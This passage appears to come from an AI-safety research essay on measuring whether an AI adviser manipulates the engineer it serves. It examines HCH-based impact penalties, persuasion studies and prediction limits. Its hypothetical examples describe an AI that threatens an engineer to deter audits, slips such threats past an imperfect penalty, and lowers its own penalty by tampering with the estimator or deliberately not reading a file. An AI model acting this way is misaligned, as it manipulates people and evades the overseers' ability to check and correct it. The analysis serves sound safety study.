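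*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides some evidence on the second point. It compared AI with people in 18,978 conversations. AI changed attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including world champions who had researched the issues in advance. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

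Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI, which normally wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The restriction may have changed other things, such as how much time listeners had to think of objections. But the result suggests that an AI can gain influence through the quantity of what it tells people, without any threat or appeal to emotion. If x could be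 any length, the HCH condition would exempt nearly all of that influence.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Comparing the engineer's answers just after a message would therefore tend to overstate the message's lasting influence, though an adviser that talks to the engineer every day could keep renewing that influence.

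### A definition, a scale or people's own judgment

Designers can probably define some kinds of manipulation sharply. A false report about gas is false whatever anyone thinks of it, and designers can write a rule against threats without a theory of free will. A single rule for all manipulation looks much less promising, because each philosophical account misses familiar cases or includes innocent ones.

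A scale may suit manipulation better than a sharp line. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no clear boundary, and that influences resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. The relevant features include exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want and departing from what anyone would expect in the situation. An impact penalty needs a number anyway, so a designer could score each message on features like these and add up the scores.

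The difficulty is choosing the weights. They should reflect how objectionable each method is, which people have to judge. If the weights were instead based on how much each method changes people's minds, the correlations in Akbulut and colleagues' study would give appeals to guilt a low or even negative weight, although people object to them.

Relying on people's own judgment of what counts as manipulation also has problems. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would be happy to have been brainwashed, so the judgment has to come beforehand. Consent in advance helps, but people who agree to therapy or coaching sometimes decide later that the therapist or coach manipulated them. One commenter suggested instructing an AI to avoid anything its user would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. Another replied that an AI with its own aims would look for methods its user wouldn't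 recognise as manipulation, or would steer the user away from asking. This is more worrying because people have a poor record of spotting false claims.

The baseline in the HCH condition offers a partial way around this because it already includes a version of the engineer whom the adviser hasn't influenced. The designers could show that engineer's HCH the proposed message, an independent check of its claims, and an account of why the adviser wants to send it, then ask whether the engineer would object to receiving it. An objection would count against the message even if its effect on the engineer's other answers matched that of x. Designers need to judge the method as well as compare effects, as orthonormal does, because Akbulut and colleagues found that one doesn't reliably predict the other. The engineer might well accept the warning about a 10% chance of bursting and reject the month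 of true stories about lazy co-workers.

Over longer periods, even this judge isn't independent. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift a culture's sense of what is acceptable, and an engineer who grew up in that culture would apply its standards even without having spoken to the adviser. Keeping the standards of an earlier generation would prevent the drift, but it would also stop people from changing their minds about manipulation for good reasons.

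## What stands in the way of computing the measure?

Asking an uninfluenced engineer's HCH to judge a message, like applying the HCH condition itself, assumes that somebody can work out what that HCH would answer. For each message it considers, the adviser at the chemical plant would have to estimate, in order:

1. the engineer's state after reading the message
2. the engineer's state if the adviser had sent nothing
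3. the answers of an HCH built on each, with x added to the input of the uninfluenced one
4. the gap between those answers over the test questions

The adviser needs all this before it sends a message, so it can't wait to see how the engineer reacts. With 50 possible messages and 100 test questions, it needs 5,000 HCH answers just for the case where the engineer has read a message.

### Why not just ask HCH?

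A commenter on orthonormal's post asked why an AI that can reason about HCH shouldn't simply ask HCH what to do. The adviser could give the sensor readings to the HCH of the engineer as they were that morning, ask which message to send, and send that message. Nobody would have to choose a penalty, a weight or a permitted statement.

Orthonormal replied that an AI might find it easier to conclude that a plan changes a person's HCH only through certain information than to calculate that HCH reliably, but admitted to having no strong arguments for this.

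Simple arithmetic gives some reason to take the idea seriously. Someone with two long shopping bills that are identical except that one includes a £5 loaf of bread knows that the totals differ by £5 without adding up either. Similarly, if the adviser's message is the bare sentence "the valve is cracked" on the engineer's usual screen, almost nothing reaches the engineer except x. Without knowing what either HCH thinks about repairs or audits, the adviser can conclude that the two nearly agree. This works best for the plainest messages. A friendly explanation with diagrams differs from x in many ways, and the adviser would need a reason to think each difference is harmless.

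A penalty can also tolerate errors that advice can't. Naiff and Goel point out that an impact estimate mainly has to be right for low-impact actions, and that overstating impact is safer than understating it. If the adviser overstates the gap, the engineer loses a useful message, but if the adviser asks HCH what to do and gets the answer wrong, it does the wrong thing.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

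Suppose the adviser's model of the engineer is too cautious and adds 0.08 to the probability of any decision to shut down. The error affects both HCHs equally, so the gap between them stays the same. The error would matter if the adviser were asking an HCH for advice, because an HCH that favours a shutdown with probability 0.45 would appear to favour it with probability 0.53, changing its answer from no to yes.

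The cancellation fails when an action changes exactly what the model gets wrong. Suppose the engineer once lost a job after questioning a manager, and the adviser's model leaves this out. The report with pressure then frightens the engineer far more than the model predicts:

| Message and question | True answers, after message and baseline | Estimated answers | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
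| Honest report, "Shut down for repair?" | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Report with pressure, "Audit the AI this month?" | 0.20 and 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The model's estimates for the honest report are wrong, but the gap between them is right. For the report with pressure, the model gets the baseline right but misses nearly all of the message's effect, so the threat passes. Such errors will occur more often than chance would produce, because an AI that picks the message that scores best after the penalty will tend to pick messages whose effects its model understates.

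### Calibration and precision

The adviser's model could be *calibrated* and still miss the threat if it is not *precise*. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is precise, in the sense meant here, if it can also tell individual cases apart. For example, someone who forecasts the local average chance of rain every day is calibrated but not precise.

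Suppose a threat lowers the probability of approving an audit by 0.50 for one engineer in 20 and has no effect on the rest. An adviser that can't tell which engineers are vulnerable will calculate an expected change of 0.025 for each engineer. This average is correct, but a limit of 0.05 would let the adviser threaten everyone, including the vulnerable engineer.

Armstrong and Levinstein saw an advantage in imprecise predictions. If an AI can't predict an event well, its probabilities for the event with and without the AI will be close. The penalty then leaves out accidental effects, such as a breakfast that changes the result of an election, and falls mainly on effects the AI could have brought about deliberately.

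That is reasonable if the AI uses the same predictions for its plans and its penalty, but an adviser may need different ones. It can learn from records that threatening messages usually get lines shut down, which is all it has to know to earn points for a shutdown. But to calculate the penalty, it has to know what the engineer would think about audits after long reflection, which no record contains. The adviser could therefore predict the effect it is rewarded for more precisely than the effect it should avoid.

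### A good model of a person isn't a good model of HCH

Even an excellent model of a person's individual answers can give poor predictions once HCH combines many of them. The post *predicting hch using expert advice* shows this with two questions. The person answers 1 to one question and 0 to the other, but the AI can't determine which, so its best prediction for each is a fair coin toss. The person's answers always add up to 1, but two independent coin tosses add up to 0 or 2 half the time.

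At the plant, the two questions could be whether gauge A is faulty and whether gauge B is. The engineer knows that exactly one is faulty. If the adviser builds trees by predicting each copy's answer separately, half of them will contain copies who believe that both gauges are faulty or that neither is. If a tree relies on ten such pairs of answers, all ten will be consistent only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰).

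The post considers a system that learns from a set of candidate predictors. It asks the real person whenever the candidates disagree too much, and gradually drops those that predict badly. If one candidate is right, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates divided by the square of the permitted error. With 100 candidates and a permitted error of 0.01, the size of the gap for the honest report, this suggests the engineer would have to answer about a million questions. The post calls the assumptions behind this result "pretty sketchy".

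Even then, a candidate could predict each answer well but get the connections between answers wrong. Detecting this error would take experiments that ask several questions together, and for a large tree these soon require a lot of resources. The post's author had "basically given up" on predicting HCH this way and reports that Paul Christiano was also pessimistic about predictions that account for the connections.

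Both were more hopeful about a tree of slightly different people. Each copy would have a personality drawn from the AI's beliefs about the real person, so one might prefer blue and the next green. According to the post, such near-clones should still be able to work together, and a majority vote among several of them on the same question would reduce errors. In the earlier example of ten steps that each go right 95% of the time, a vote of three at each step would raise the chance of a correct result from about 60% to about 93%, if the errors are independent.

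This may be good enough for advice, but it's less clear that it suits a measure of influence on one particular engineer. If the AI doesn't know that the engineer is afraid of managers, few of the near-clones will share that fear, and a majority vote will remove the few that do.

The post also mentions Christiano's idea for avoiding false predictions of rare, bad answers, which is to give each answer the lowest probability that any credible predictor gives it, then rescale. This rule could make manipulation harder to detect. If one predictor gives a 1% chance that the engineer would now hand over all the alarms and another gives a one-in-a-million chance, the rule keeps the lower figure, so the first predictor's warning is lost.

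In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Rafael Harth describes building the tree from trained predictors one level at a time, with each new predictor learning from the level before. The full tree would need infinitely many rounds of training. Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation would be enough. It's hard to see how anyone could test that for the questions that matter most here, such as "who should be able to switch the adviser off?", because people can't check the answers as they can with multiplication.

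Large organisations split up hard questions, and they often struggle to work out whose contribution led to a good result. They may be a poor guide to HCH, though, because employees are expensive, have different interests and have reasons to exaggerate their own part. Copies of one engineer share the engineer's values, and a designer could add more copies just to check the others' work. This removes one cause of the difficulty, but it doesn't show that the copies would know which of a thousand partial answers to trust.

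### When the gap is infinite

Suppose the adviser somehow has both sets of answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the engineer's HCH might now give an answer that the baseline HCH would never give. Such an answer may deserve a large penalty, but a baseline probability of zero can also be a sampling error. If the adviser estimates the baseline from 200 simulated runs, an answer with a true probability of 0.01 will be missing about 13% of the time. An honest report could then get an infinite penalty because the sample missed that answer.

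Giving every answer some minimum probability avoids the infinity, but the result depends on the minimum. Suppose the question is who should control the alarms. The baseline HCH answers "the engineer" with probability 0.90 and "the engineer and the AI together" with probability 0.10. After the adviser's message, "the engineer" falls to 0.89, "the engineer and the AI together" stays at 0.10, and a new answer, "the AI alone", gets 0.01. The divergence is about 0.12 bits with a minimum of one in a million and about 0.32 bits with a minimum of one in a trillion, although nothing about the engineer differs between the two calculations.

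Armstrong and Levinstein suggested trying divergences that can't become infinite, such as bounded Bregman divergences, but left open whether these would work. The total variation distance and the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* are also bounded. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two and never exceeds 1 bit.

| Measure | Honest report moves the repair answer from 0.90 to 0.89 | Message creates a 0.01 chance of "the AI alone" |
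|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.0008 bits | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0002 bits | 0.005 bits |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence seems the best of these, because it penalizes the new answer about 26 times as much as the honest report, and one missing sample can't determine the whole result. But like any bounded penalty, it works only if the designers also cap the objective.

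Small gaps take many runs to estimate under any of these measures, and each run is an entire tree. For an answer with a probability near 0.90, about 1,800 independent runs on each side still leave a typical error of 0.01 in the gap, which is as large as the honest report's whole effect. Using the same random draws on both sides would reduce the number of runs needed, because errors shared by both sides cancel.

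### A penalty that the AI calculates for itself

The AI calculates the impact penalty with its own estimates, and Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems with their approach. An AI that could alter its estimator might lower the penalty without lowering its impact.

They consider the reply that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but don't find this fully reassuring. Much depends on how the designers specify the estimator. If they define it as whatever comes out of a certain box, the AI can tamper with the box. Even with a sound mathematical definition, the AI might alter the data before they reach the estimator.

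Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper is stronger here than in ordinary reward tampering, where a system interferes with the signal that rewards it. A system that fakes its reward gains only the reward, but an AI that falsely believes its impact is low is free to pursue its goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem.

The adviser could get a higher score without rewriting any code, by leaving a file unread. Suppose the engineer's personnel file mentions that the engineer lost a job after an argument with a manager. If the adviser reads the file, its estimate of the threat's effect on the audit question rises from 0.01 to 0.50. With a weight of 20 and the scores from the earlier example, the threat's score then falls from 9.7 points to −0.1. The honest report scores 8.7 either way, so reading the file lowers the adviser's best available score from 9.7 to 8.7.

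Learning can also change the measure without any tampering. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who loses their religious faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy matters. Similarly, an adviser might replace a rough idea of "trust" with a hundred finer variables and find that no single one changes much when the adviser flatters the engineer.

A separate estimator that the AI can't alter would help with both problems. Naiff and Goel suggest training a classifier on people's ratings of impact, but warn that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The designers would also have to give the estimator information that the AI has no reason to collect, such as the personnel file, which raises privacy concerns.

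### How errors narrow the safe range

When the gaps were known exactly, the honest report scored highest at any weight between about 2 and 790. Suppose the adviser instead overstates the honest report's gap and understates the threat's gap by the same amount.

| Error in each gap | Estimated gaps, honest report and threat | Weights at which the honest report scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 and 0.50 | 2 to 790 |
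| 0.10 | 0.11 and 0.40 | 3.4 to 72 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 and 0.30 | 11 to 38 |
| 0.23 | 0.24 and 0.27 | None |

The designers don't know the errors, so they don't know which row describes their case. Lowering the weight gradually from a high setting works only if they notice when the adviser has become dangerous. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI may foresee long-term effects that people don't, so a setting could look safe to the designers when it isn't.

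Armstrong and Levinstein worried that in many cases there might be no safe setting. People might report and discuss the fact that the AI did something, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI. An AI able to predict such consequences would have to either do nothing or have a large impact. The HCH condition handles this better because x can include the fact that the adviser sent a report, but this only works for consequences the designers thought to put in x.

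### How well can models predict one person?

Researchers have made progress on simulating particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and experiments. The researchers gave language models different amounts of this material and had them predict withheld answers.

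On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, models given only a person's demographics predicted their answers correctly 60.4% of the time. With the interview and other survey answers, they reached 72.8%. When the participants were asked again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. A model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. The additional material didn't improve predictions of choices in economic games played for money.

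Those figures look close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency. But the 60.4% from demographics alone suggests that a model can get a lot right with very little information about someone. To measure how well models capture what is specific to an individual, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed four other datasets and compared the models with a simple rule that predicts the average answer to each question for everybody.

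The simple rule scored higher than the model in all four. In one dataset of 2,058 people, the model scored 72.7 out of 100, the average answer 75.6, and people's own earlier answers 81.6. Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how each person differed from the average. About 61% of that variation was stable when people answered again roughly four weeks later, so there was much to predict, but the model's predictions accounted for about 5%.

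Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this part, and the model recovered about a tenth.

This is discouraging for the HCH condition, since a model that treats every engineer as the average engineer will miss a threat that works only on a particular one. But the models did better on ten questions about support for policies, where they recovered about a quarter of the question-specific variation, compared with less than 1% on 29 other questions. Orthonormal's approval questions are about an AI's policies, so they might also be easier to predict.

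Training on more answers hasn't solved the problem. In a collection of 210 social science experiments, one trained model accounted for 7.6% of people's differences from the average in studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new studies. The test questions for an adviser would often be new because they concern plans nobody has seen before.

The HCH condition needs the *difference* between two answers, though, and a model might predict that better than it predicts either answer, but the evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues found that simulated people tended to react too strongly to experimental treatments, and that better material reduced this and other distortions without removing them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models reacted to changes in wording that made no difference to people. This is a particular danger when one simulated engineer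 has read a chatty message and the other a bare sentence, because the model's two answers may differ where the real engineer's wouldn't.

Consistency is easier to achieve. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 23 of 31 models repeated their own answers at least as reliably as people do in published studies. This is only slightly reassuring, because a simulation that always gives the average person's answer is perfectly consistent. There may also be a trade-off between matching individuals and matching the spread of answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that better individual matches can make the spread less accurate, which matters because the HCH condition compares whole distributions.

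In all these studies, researchers could check their predictions against what people said. Nobody can do that for HCH, so a designer would have to assume that a model good at predicting an engineer's quick answers is also good at predicting considered ones.

### A reader who can start again

The comparison is much easier when the reader is a language model, because researchers can run the model again without the message. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did the Model Use That?* to find out when outside information changes a model's answer. They asked a question with, for example, a user's suggested answer attached. If the model gave that answer, they removed the suggestion and asked four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the same answer came up at most once, and as not influential if it came up at least three times. They did not score cases where it came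 up twice.

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether models could report this influence themselves. Eleven frontier models did this poorly, with balanced accuracies between 0.50 (chance) and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged at most 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training a small open model on the results of the reruns raised its balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. So asking an untrained model what influenced it is a poor substitute for rerunning it without the information.

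Removing a message gives the comparison with the null action. To apply something like the HCH condition, a researcher could replace the message with x and compare the model's answers to a list of test questions with and without the replacement. This would be a practical way to test choices of x, distance and questions before relying on them for people.

Four reruns can detect only large effects. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time anyway, the test still classifies the suggestion as influential in about 31% of cases. The test also fails to detect information that strengthens an answer the model would have given regardless, and it takes more computation with each added piece of information. Zhou and colleagues mostly used questions with one short answer, which are easier to compare than an engineer's opinions about oversight.

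A person who has read a message can no longer be tested as if they hadn't. An engineer who has read the threat will remember it even if asked to ignore it. Asking the test questions beforehand provides a comparison, but the engineer may remember their earlier answers, and people's answers shift over a few weeks even when nobody is trying to influence them. In the dataset with repeated answers, such shifts made up about 39% of the variation in how people differed from the average.

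Experiments on people get around this by giving the message to one random group and withholding it from another. That estimates the average effect, which could be close to zero even if the message badly frightened one engineer in 20. The designers can run a simulated engineer as often as they like, with the threat, with x or with nothing, but the result depends on whether the simulation includes the job that the real engineer lost.
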